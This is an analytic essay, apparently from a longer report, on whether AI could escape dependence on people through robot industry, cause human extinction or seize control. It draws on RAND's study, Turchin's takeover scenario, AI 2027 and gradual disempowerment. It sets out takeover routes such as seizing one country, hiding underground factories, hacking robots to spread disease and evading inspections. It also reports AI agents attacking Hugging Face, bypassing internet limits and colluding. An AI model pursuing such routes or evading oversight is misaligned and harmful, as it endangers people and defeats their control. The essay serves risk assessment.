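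The parts would be harder. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, which are precise gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. The world's current output of two kinds of reducer is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every one went into a humanoid. Hands as complicated as those on Tesla's latest robot could triple the number of reducers each humanoid needs.

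Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly humanoid production could grow if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. They think an annual rate of 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusual luck. These estimates assume that ordinary people run the factories and that robots don't help to build more robots, so a superintelligence might do better. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, superintelligent AIs reach a million robots of various kinds a month within about a year of starting. That is 12 million a year, roughly the top of Denain and Rivière's range, in a third of the time. Their analysis doesn't rule this out, but the gear-makers would have to expand extraordinarily quickly.

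### How fast an automated industry could double

Doubling the number of robots wouldn't help an AI much unless the mines, power stations and chip factories doubled as well. Several estimates put the doubling time for a whole automated industry at about a year. *The industrial explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that AI-directed human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that robot factories could then copy themselves about once a year with existing technology. It also describes a later stage with much smaller machines, but that stage couldn't happen if nanotechnology were impossible.

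The scenario in *AI 2027* uses a similar figure, partly because a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is a rough guide at best, because the factory produces cars rather than the parts of another factory, and the comparison leaves out the steelworks and power stations that supply it. *AI 2027* cites Forethought's work and largely agrees with it, so the two estimates are not independent.

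Binder's estimate has a firmer basis because it uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings each one owns. Binder assumed that robots did all the work and that the economy reinvested everything it made, then calculated how fast it could grow with 2017 production methods. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after including the time it takes to build things. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years.

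Each industry in these tables averages many products, so the calculation could miss a part that only one company knows how to make. Binder finds that growth would hardly slow if robots and chips cost ten times as much, but that doesn't show what would happen if a lithography machine were unavailable. He also assumes that AIs can already do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Even then, the build-up would start slowly, because there are so few robots and machine tools to begin with. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

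Much faster estimates usually come from biology. Kokotajlo says a robot economy might in principle double every few weeks, because grass does, or even every few hours, because algae do. He offers this as an upper limit and expects growth to begin far more slowly. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, call such comparisons weak evidence, since nobody knows whether they apply to machines. They prefer detailed engineering studies. In one they mention, by Binder, a very simple solar power system built by plentiful robots could double within weeks, but solar panels are only one part of the supply chain.

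A doubling time of one or two years would fit Cotra's forecast if AIs that can control robots well arrive by about 2030, and Lee's equally well if they arrive in 2060.

### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee named many of the same things when asked what they would watch for over the next two or three years. Cotra would move her forecast for robots later if general-purpose robots stopped improving. In 2025 Google DeepMind released videos of robots coping with small changes in their surroundings, and she expects that technology to become noticeably better within a couple of years. She would also like to see a graph of progress in robot hands and find out whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million. If someone could, the obstacle would be cost, which usually falls as production grows, but Lee's position would look stronger if nobody could build one at any price.

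Lee would watch how many humanoids companies build, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in their numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. He focuses on humanoids because he expects specialised machines to improve anyway without replacing the people who work alongside them. Cotra would count any automation that took over more of the supply chain.

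By Lee's own test, the tripling of shipments in 2026 should already count a little in Cotra's favour. It would count for more if the robots were going into factories. Repairs are harder to judge. City News Service reports that the robots at the bearing factory now meet the required standard for time between breakdowns, but doesn't give the figure in hours.

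## Could an AI with conventional industry kill everyone?

In the nanotechnology scenario, the same machines end the AI's dependence on the power grid and kill everyone. Mines, chip factories and robots could also end that dependence, but the AI would still need a way to kill more than eight billion people, some of whom live on remote islands or in polar research stations.

RAND, an American research organisation, tried to find out whether AI could have any means of killing everyone. It published the results in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too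 adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

The researchers then tried to prove themselves wrong. They took nuclear war, disease and climate change, which many people already regard as existential threats, and worked out how an AI might use each one to kill everybody. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to try.

The RAND researchers also ignored anything short of extinction, which is a stricter standard than many people use. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes events that kill "almost all" humans. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who talk about AI "doom" mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. A catastrophe that spared a few thousand people would not meet RAND's standard, because Vermeer thinks even that few could eventually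 revive the species.

The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis rather easy to defend, since a plan could be quite likely to work without being certain to. The researchers' findings about each threat are therefore more useful than their conclusion about the hypothesis.

### Warheads, diseases and gases

Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched them all. The explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

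The comparison with the meteor shows that a nuclear winter would be milder than one particular catastrophe, but nobody knows how mild it would have to be for people to survive. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* notes only that some past cataclysms might wipe out humans if they happened today.

An expert commission convened by the medical journal The Lancet is more pessimistic about nuclear war. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100* reports that the commission placed only two threats in its highest category, those that could lead to human extinction this century, namely nuclear conflict, including the famine that would follow, and the malicious use of AI. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the commission argues the famine would affect every region, including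 those far from the fighting, though a Lancet editorial calls the likelihood of both dangers low. Famine is a good reason to expect deaths in countries that nobody bombs, but it need not kill everyone in any region, especially since a much smaller population would need much less food. RAND's conclusion about literal extinction therefore seems more likely to be right.

RAND's researchers also doubted that an AI could get the weapons launched. They considered whether governments might give AI a part in nuclear decisions, and whether an AI might deceive the people in charge or take control without permission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), they thought strict safeguards prevent this "at present", but that this could change if governments brought AI into the chain of decisions or an AI broke into it.

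The claim about survivors depends on the number of warheads, not on those safeguards. The world had roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, so the total can be much larger than 12,000. An AI with its own mines, reactors and factories might be able to add to the weapons people had already built.

Diseases were harder to assess. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill more than 99.9999%. Vermeer writes that someone probably could design a combination of pathogens that came close to 100%, and he calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The report's conclusion is a little more cautious. As quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario but "cannot rule out the possibility".

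The researchers think the greatest difficulty would be reaching people who isolated themselves. An isolated community would have a much better chance of lasting than scattered survivors would. If one person in 10,000 were immune to a disease, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, many of whom might never find each other. An island that the disease never reached would keep its families, boats and skills. An AI would have to find communities like this and kill them some other way.

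Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with research that could have made a virus more dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times. RAND expected people rather than an autonomous AI to oversee and carry out any biological attack.

The strongest case against RAND's hypothesis came from climate change. Vermeer thinks people would survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. He writes that a few hundred megatons of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. The world produces more plastic than that each year.

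The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of the hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute, since a hostile government might in principle do the same thing without it. The comparison with plastic could also understate the difficulty, because plastic comes from an enormous industry that took decades to build. An AI would need an industry of comparable size and would have to avoid or defeat international monitoring. An AI that already ran a large industry would be much closer to having the necessary capacity.

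RAND therefore found one threat that would probably leave survivors, one whose outcome it couldn't determine, and one that could kill everyone if an AI managed to carry it out. Overall, Vermeer thinks extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause, but that it is "not absurd" to think one could.

### Four requirements

Vermeer and his colleagues identified four things an AI would need:

1. It must have the objective of causing human extinction.
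2. It must control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It must be able to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide what it is doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It must be able to keep running without people to maintain it.

They concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that had them all, perhaps without meaning to.

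An automated supply chain would let an AI control physical systems and survive without people. AI Impacts stressed survival for the sake of the AI's own future, but RAND considers it necessary for killing everyone, because the infrastructure the AI runs on would otherwise almost certainly shut down before the AI had found the last survivors.

This is convincing for disease but less so for greenhouse gases, which would go on heating the planet after the AI had stopped working. According to The Sociable, the report's minimum requirements for the greenhouse gas scenario are large-scale chemical production, concealment and the objective of causing extinction, but not survival without people. So an AI that didn't care about its own future might not need an independent industry, though it would still need somebody to make the gases.

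RAND's researchers examined the threats separately but accepted that a capable enemy would probably combine them. Each threat would then need to kill fewer people, since one could kill those another had missed. The researchers also pointed out that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. This makes it less reassuring that nuclear weapons can't cause extinction on their own, because they might still contribute to it.

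Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The report argues that an AI could not heat the planet this much unintentionally, because it would have to hide what it was doing from people. This argument is sensible as long as people could stop the AI if they found out. If they couldn't, the AI would not need to hide anything, and it might heat the planet for reasons unrelated to them.

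### Taking control first

A month after RAND's report, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, published a reply. It argued that people who seize power do it by showing enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless, and seldom by killing everyone they want to rule.

The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The deaths were roughly 0.01% of the population, and the same share of the world today would be about a million people. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, and one of its defenders allowed the AI billions of years.

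In this argument, an AI might also gain control without a bombing raid, by manipulating what people believe through the media, or by stealing money from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and hiring people to do whatever it needed. The Observatory admits that all this is speculative, and that the dispute depends on which scenarios people find plausible.

The bombing of Rotterdam is not a very good model for a permanent takeover. The German army had already invaded the Netherlands, so the bombing alone did not produce the surrender. The Dutch could also expect that most of them would live if they surrendered, whereas people who expected an AI to exterminate them would have much less reason to stop fighting. The occupation ended after five years because other countries' armies defeated Germany. An AI that ruled the whole world would have no such enemies, but it would first have to take control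 of every country that might resist it.

A commenter on the reply accused the Observatory of moving the goalposts. The commenter said RAND had deliberately considered only ways of causing extinction, so the natural response would be to describe one that RAND had missed. The Observatory's side answered that control makes killing easier, because a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another. This has happened many times in history, sometimes with very simple weapons.

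But those genocides left the killers alive. As with a captive workforce, an AI would need machines to replace its helpers before it could kill them too. Under the Observatory's argument, an AI would have more time to meet RAND's requirement that it be able to run without people, but it would still have to meet it.

More time would reduce some of the obstacles RAND described. Isolated communities would be much less of a problem for an AI with a working industry and no deadline, and it would no longer have to hide. If it gained control without killing many people, the economy would keep running while it built robots. The Observatory makes a good case that RAND's conclusion that extinction would be very hard to achieve applies mainly to an AI that attacks while people are still in charge.

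RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone. The Observatory's reply mostly addresses whether an AI could take over, rather than how likely extinction is. It argues that an AI could, using a historical analogy and some possible methods. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause a loss of control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, and the Observatory's reply doesn't show that they will.

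### One country, then the rest

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly, wrote in September 2026 that specific scenarios of how AI would end humanity are "very difficult to convey", according to the Los Angeles Times. Turchin describes one in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He assumes that nanotechnology doesn't work and that no AI can have an IQ above 1,000, because most people find such a world more believable.

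First, the AI gains control of one country. It might advise a politician who wins an election, run a system of electronic government or arrange a military coup. Turchin doubts anybody would simply put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because the people who look after them are very cautious. The AI would instead get the weapons when it took over the state.

He considers why an AI that could do this once would not do it everywhere. He answers that countries have different systems of government, so a method that worked in one might fail in another, and it would be hard to succeed in all of them at the same time. Meanwhile, other AIs might take over other countries and become rivals with their own armies and industries.

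Next, the AI builds an industry in which robots make more robots. Turchin expects the robots to include humanoids, mainly because they can operate machinery designed for people. The AI would build as much as possible underground for secrecy and protection, so it couldn't rely on sunlight for energy. He calls chip factories "the main difficulty".

Only then does it attack the rest of the world, using several weapons together, much as RAND thought a capable enemy might. Turchin notes that people could make such an attack too, but it would also kill most of the population of the country that launched it. That gives any government a strong reason not to try. An AI with an independent industry would not have that reason, and by then its robots and hidden data centres might survive the retaliation. The robots would therefore make the AI much harder to deter, as well as keeping it running afterwards.

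The industrial build-up is the weakest step, and chips are the weakest part of it. Turchin allows about a year for it, although his scenario calls for a robot economy that rivals the whole world's. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so an AI that controlled the US economy would need two doublings. Even at Binder and Forethought's rate of about one doubling a year, this would take two years, and Binder expects electricity generation to grow more slowly at first. Turchin suggests North Korea as a place where an AI might gain power as a secret adviser. Its economy is thousands of times smaller than the world's, so the AI would need about 12 doublings.

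Perhaps an AI could win with a much smaller industry than Turchin assumes. It would still need chips, and even an AI in control of the United States would depend on imported lithography machines. It could stockpile imported chips and attack before they wore out, then send robots to run any foreign factories still standing. But it would have to learn how to operate those factories after killing the people who knew how, and AI Impacts thought that attempting this would probably doom the AI.

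Alternatively, the AI could take over more countries before it attacked. Turchin suggests that this might be more productive than fighting them. It would solve the chip problem, because the AI would control the suppliers and their engineers, but it would also make war less necessary. The easiest version of his scenario may therefore end with the AI in control and most people still alive, and the AI would need some further reason to kill them.

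### Heat and land

An AI might not need to attack people to kill them. If it kept expanding its industry without caring about people, it could eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

In a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as The Spectator summarises it, solar cells darken the sky, crops fail, and the planet heats up until the oceans boil, killing anyone still alive. The story relies on nano-factories and tiny fusion generators that copy themselves every hour. But the heating doesn't depend on nanotechnology, because machines of any size turn nearly all the energy they use into heat.

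Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* how long an Earth-like planet could stay habitable if its industry's energy use kept growing exponentially. They find that with growth of about 1% a year, the planet would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy came from a star or from the planet's own fuels.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. People use about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. For industry to produce as much heat as the planet gets from the Sun, its energy use would have to double this many times:

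number of doublings = log₂(120,000 / 20) ≈ 12.6

At 1% growth, each doubling takes about 70 years, so this would take nearly 900 years. Earth's average surface temperature would then be about 70 °C, if nothing changed except the amount of heat the planet had to radiate away. An industry that started at today's energy use and doubled every year would reach that point in under 13 years, or in about 25 if it doubled every two years.

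Much of the damage would come near the end. When industrial heat reached a tenth of the heat from sunlight, the planet would have warmed by about 7 °C. Some people could probably survive that, for the same reasons Vermeer expects them to survive ordinary climate change. But if industrial heat doubled every year, the average temperature would reach 70 °C only a little over three years later.

An AI with today's technology couldn't produce this much heat. At the final rate, the world's known reserves of coal, oil and gas would last less than a week. The AI would need fusion, a vast number of advanced nuclear reactors or power beamed from space. A superintelligence might well develop one of these, but the scenario would then share a problem with nanotechnology, because it depends on technology that nobody has built on anything like that scale. Fusion is more plausible than diamondoid bacteria,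 since the physics is well understood and experimental reactors exist.

If the AI used ordinary solar panels instead, it would run out of land before it overheated the planet. Panels on the ground add relatively little heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. Supplying all the energy people use today would take roughly 500,000 square kilometres of panels, about the area of Spain. If that area doubled eight times, the panels would cover nearly all the land on Earth. Farmland would be attractive much earlier, since it is often flat, sunny and close to roads.

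Losing farmland could starve billions of people, but it would be less likely to kill everyone. An AI would have little use for solar panels on a cold, cloudy island where people lived mainly on fish, so it might leave such places alone for a long time.

Pollution could reach people anywhere. The greenhouse gases that RAND considers most dangerous are products that industry can already make, and a few hundred megatons would be a modest amount for an industry much larger than today's. If an AI found these gases useful and had no reason to prevent leaks, it could heat the whole planet without aiming for extinction. Vermeer's claim that this couldn't happen by accident assumes that people could still stop it. The AI would have some reason to limit the heat, because its chips need cooling and a hotter planet makes that harder. But machines could tolerate conditions that people could not, so the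 AI might not limit the heat enough for people to survive.

Such an industry might also develop without any AI seizing power. One AI researcher expects companies to automate one industry after another until the automated industries can support each other without human workers or customers. The researcher gives a 35% chance of extinction from the initial development of AGI, and a further 50% chance that people survive that but gradually give up control, then die from pollution, resource shortages, war or some combination. On this view, most of the danger of giving up control falls between 2030 and 2040, and the last people would die between 2040 and 2050. Healthcare is one of the researcher's main hopes for preventing this, because people are its final customers and still have some influence over it.

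A reader objected that most ways AI could cause extinction within the next decade involve technology so advanced that AI wouldn't need this gradual process. For the researcher's dates to hold, the whole supply chain would also have to run without people no later than the 2040s. That is consistent with Cotra's forecast but not with Lee's median of fifty years.

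## Would people notice and stop an AI that was building its own industry?

An AI that depends on ordinary factories and robots must build them, or get people to build them, before it can survive without people. That takes years, and for most of that time people could still cut off its power. The AI in Yudkowsky's story avoids this risk because its machines are too small to see and are ready within weeks.

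Suppose an AI secretly controls a thousandth of the world's industry and wants to control half. That requires nine doublings, which would take nine hours for replicators that doubled every hour but nine years for an industry that doubled every year. Even at the start, the industry would be hard to hide. A thousandth of the energy people use is about 20 billion watts, close to the full capacity of the Three Gorges Dam, the world's largest power station.

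A longer build-up gives people more chances to catch the AI. If they had a 5% chance each month of finding out what it was doing and stopping it, its chance of lasting five years would be:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

If an AI building its own industry had a 95% chance of getting through any one month without being caught, and each month gave people a fresh chance to catch it, it would have less than a 5% chance of getting through five years. But if people kept missing the same thing for the same reason, for example because the AI itself ran the inspections, more time would help them much less.

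Delay would also give rival AIs time to catch up. Turchin, in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, suggests that the AI might hack projects abroad to slow other AIs and to stop anyone discovering its hidden economy. Such attacks might work, but each one would be another thing people could discover.

### Sabotage between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country trying to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Rivals would have reason to act because a country that controlled a much more powerful AI could dictate terms to everyone else, and if it lost control, the AI would threaten everyone. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because an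 attack would destroy both sides.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a rival could escalate against an AI project, starting with spying. The rival could then sabotage the project secretly, for example by getting insiders to tamper with the training data. If that failed, it could openly hack the cooling systems or a nearby power plant. Finally, it might bomb the data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.

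Large AI sites are easy targets. Satellites can spot an undeclared data centre, and nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An underground site would also be very hard to enlarge later and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Rivals would have years to sabotage it during construction.

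Spying seems feasible too. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security staff at AI companies assume the Chinese government has probably penetrated their systems already.

An AI's chip factories and power stations would be at least as exposed as its data centres. Building them underground, as in Turchin's scenario, might hide them from satellites but would probably also slow the construction that makes the AI vulnerable.

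It is less clear that governments would attack. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. They also mention Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran went on enriching uranium. So states sometimes sabotage a dangerous project, but they may also decide to live with it or only manage to delay it.

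Sabotage also works best against a project housed in a few large buildings. If an AI already ran businesses and factories all over the world, a rival would have to attack many data centres at once. Hendrycks and colleagues place such attacks at the top of their escalation ladder, alongside threats to targets unrelated to AI. A country whose own economy ran on the same AI would have even less reason to attack.

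The AI might not need to build the robots. In another of their scenarios, an AI hacks into robots that companies have made for warehouses, factories and homes, and uses them to spread diseases. It then rebuilds the world's infrastructure for itself, over many human lifetimes if necessary. This AI would still have to restart chip-making before its chips wore out, and the scenario doesn't cover how it would do this. But inspectors looking for a secret robot factory would find nothing, because people would have built the robots openly and for their own reasons.

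### When people do the building

Defenders of the wider argument also reply more generally that nobody would try to stop the construction, because companies would be doing it for profit and governments for military advantage. In a summary of *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project writes that the AI has little trouble getting people to deploy it widely, since "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways".

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is secretly sabotaging work on alignment. Someone leaks their memo about it to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and foreign governments demand a pause. But the evidence is circumstantial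 and DeepCent is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, but the American president refuses because the United States is winning.

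In 2028, each country's AI convinces its own military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments then set up special economic zones for new factories, with few regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come to work there for very high wages. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories.

In 2029, the two AIs propose a peace deal under which a new AI, supposedly loyal to both countries, will replace them. The new AI is really a compromise between the two AIs. It expands its industry, with permission, until people are in the way, and in 2030 it kills them.

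Everybody in this story can see the factories, and the rest of the world watches the military build-up "in horror". Satellites and factory inspections would not have helped much, because the AI only has to hide its goals.

Even if construction takes years, people may also notice it too late to stop the AI. According to *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month when people have any plausible chance of controlling their future, and the special economic zones don't appear until 2028. By the time there is anything large to see, people have already decided to trust the AI.

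Whether people would notice and stop the AI depends heavily on how persuasive it is. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-writers, Agent-5 lobbies and gives advice as people do, only much better. They don't claim it could talk anyone into anything, and they think the story would still make sense if it were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That last claim is hard to believe, because a typical lobbyist would be facing an angry public, a hostile Congress and opposition from most of America's allies, and lobbyists with easier jobs often lose.

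Rival AIs don't protect people in the story either. DeepCent's AI works out what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same, but it bargains with Agent-5 instead of warning anyone. This assumes that both AIs are misaligned and can trust each other enough to make a deal.

The real industry also looks more crowded than the one in the scenario, so AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. Having more AIs makes it more likely that one will side with people or fail to reach a bargain, but each company also has less time for caution.

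### What refusing would cost

The people in *AI 2027* could have refused several times. If two committee members had changed their votes, OpenBrain would have stopped using Agent-4 while it investigated, and would have lost much of its two-month lead. Most of the public wanted the president to negotiate, and he could have accepted China's offer, but he would have given up a likely victory. Generals could have kept people in charge of weapons, at the risk of losing to a country that didn't. Governments could have refused to approve the economic zones, but they would have given up jobs, tax revenue and weapons they thought they needed.

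The scenario has an alternative ending, beginning at the same committee meeting, in which people slow down and keep control. In the scenario, then, disaster is still avoidable at that point. But Kokotajlo calls this ending a "terrifying path" and would much prefer an earlier agreement between countries to relying on one company to stop at the last minute.

Stopping AI gets harder as people come to depend on it, so it is easiest at the beginning, when the evidence of danger is also weakest. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this dependence to reliance on the power grid, which nobody can switch off without enormous disruption. They also think officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. By contrast, before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere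 at three in a million.

Countries would each give up less by stopping if they agreed to stop together. The main obstacle to an agreement is that each would suspect the others of running a secret data centre. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that inspectors wouldn't need to find every chip, because if they could account for the great majority, the hidden remainder would be too small to be a serious threat. He thinks it would be relatively easy to check where chips are and whether they are switched on, but harder to tell whether they are training a new AI or running an existing one.

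So few companies can make the best chips and lithography machines that inspectors could count most of them where they are made. But an agreement that only banned AI training would not stop an existing AI from directing the construction of robot factories. Governments would also have to limit what people let the AI do.

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay by a writer with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, notes that "pausing AI" might mean stopping the training of new models, the release of existing ones, or all research. A pause in training alone could make companies compete even harder to sell the models they have. This would help an AI that needs an industry, since wider sales would bring more money, more data centres and more reasons to build robots.

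The same essay is more hopeful about warning signs. Its writer finds *AI 2027* more realistic than the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but thinks people heading towards such a disaster should be able to see it coming. The writer argues that current AIs misbehave in ways connected to their assigned tasks. They may cheat at a task or pursue it too eagerly, but they don't generally pretend to do it while secretly working towards an unrelated goal. If so, developers can use one AI to monitor another, because the two have different tasks and no common plan.

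The writer accepts that more capable AIs might start to scheme, and that testing for scheming will get harder as they get better at recognising tests. People would then need to notice that AIs had started scheming before the AIs became good at hiding it.

### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 tested, on a small scale, how quickly developers notice that their AIs are doing something unauthorised and whether they stop.

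Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. It thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation was scored. This partly fits the hopeful essay, because that aim was closely connected to the agents' task. But hundreds of agents also cooperated in something nobody had authorised, which makes it riskier to assume that AI monitors would never cooperate with the AIs they watch. However, these agents shared a task, while a monitor would have a different task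 from the AIs it watches.

Other incidents took longer to become public. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its AIs had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, some of which dated back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The earliest breach may therefore have become public about three months or more after it happened, though Anthropic could have discovered it well before announcing it.

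Both companies then paused or delayed some of their work. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and that it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

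On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and, by 25 September, had said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

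These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI gave up time and a planned release while it had strong rivals. But the August pauses were short, and on 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a model it had placed in its highest risk category for cybersecurity. Nobody has yet shown that a company would stay paused for a year while a competitor overtook it.

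The incidents are also weak evidence about a more capable AI. They include only the actions that somebody discovered, and these AIs left plenty of traces. A superintelligence that wanted to take over might appear to behave perfectly until it had enough robots, as the final AI in *AI 2027* does, in which case no incident would prompt a pause before then.

The ease of stopping a training run is weak evidence that people would shut down an AI's physical industry. A developer can stop a run almost immediately, and most people won't notice. Closing thousands of factories that supplied a country's income and weapons would be a much harder decision, and workers, investors and generals would all have reasons to oppose it.

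### Losing control when nobody plans it

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a scheming AI for people to catch. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if no AI schemes.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies and governments need people. Workers' pay makes up about 60% of the US economy, and consumers do about 70% of the spending, so companies mostly make what people want. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey. They think this dependence protects people at least as much as voting does, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it.

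If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, the protection weakens. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its army or economy falls behind its rivals. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies and have less reason to care what citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that depend on oil revenue. Machines also replace the police and soldiers who might have refused to fire on a crowd.

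At first, people might lose only their influence while becoming richer than ever. Later, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many people couldn't afford food. Kulveit and colleagues say this could plausibly lead to extinction, but they argue for the loss of control in much more detail. People who had lost all influence might still survive on whatever resources the machines left unused, unless the growing industry made the planet uninhabitable.

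Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might be unable to stop it even if they noticed, because each safeguard depends on others that are weakening at the same time. For example, people might ask the government to protect their incomes, but companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence the government and public opinion. If the government did pay everyone an income, people would depend completely on a government that no longer needed them.

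People could still refuse at many points. Governments could require human approval for important decisions, stop AIs from owning property, or tax AI companies and use the money to support human work. Kulveit and colleagues recommend looking into such measures but expect them mostly to delay the problem. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. And if only some countries adopt the rules, the most powerful economies may become the ones where people have the least say.

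The faster an automated economy grows, the more a country gives up by limiting AI. Suppose one country limits AI and grows by 3% a year while its rival's economy doubles every year. If they start out equal, the rival's economy will be nearly 28 times as large after five years. Few governments would accept that. But if AI only raised the rival's growth to 5% a year, the cautious country would be about 10% behind after five years, and many voters might accept that to keep humans in charge. Growth is more likely to be slow in a world without nanotechnology, at least at first, so people there would find it easier to limit AI.

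Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this leave out social conflict. He says they include plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse but none that restrains it, so in them society slides towards disaster without any real opposition. He also points out that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank, the belief that AI is about to take over could cause strikes, bans or political upheaval long before any takeover. He calls this kind of disruption a "social singularity".

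This is a fair criticism of how smoothly events unfold in the story, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to fail. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He expects countries to react differently and adopt AI at different speeds, and under those conditions cautious countries could lose out to reckless ones. Conflict over AI could also give governments another reason to automate their armies.

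Opponents would have a strong advantage as long as the AI supply chain needed people, because workers could strike. If tens of millions of workers keep AI running, as Cotra guessed, a strike by a small share of them could stop it, wherever the factories were. Even the people doing Lee's last 1% of jobs would have a lot of leverage. They would have less if only a few thousand of them were left, since a government or company could pay them very well, watch them closely and train replacements.

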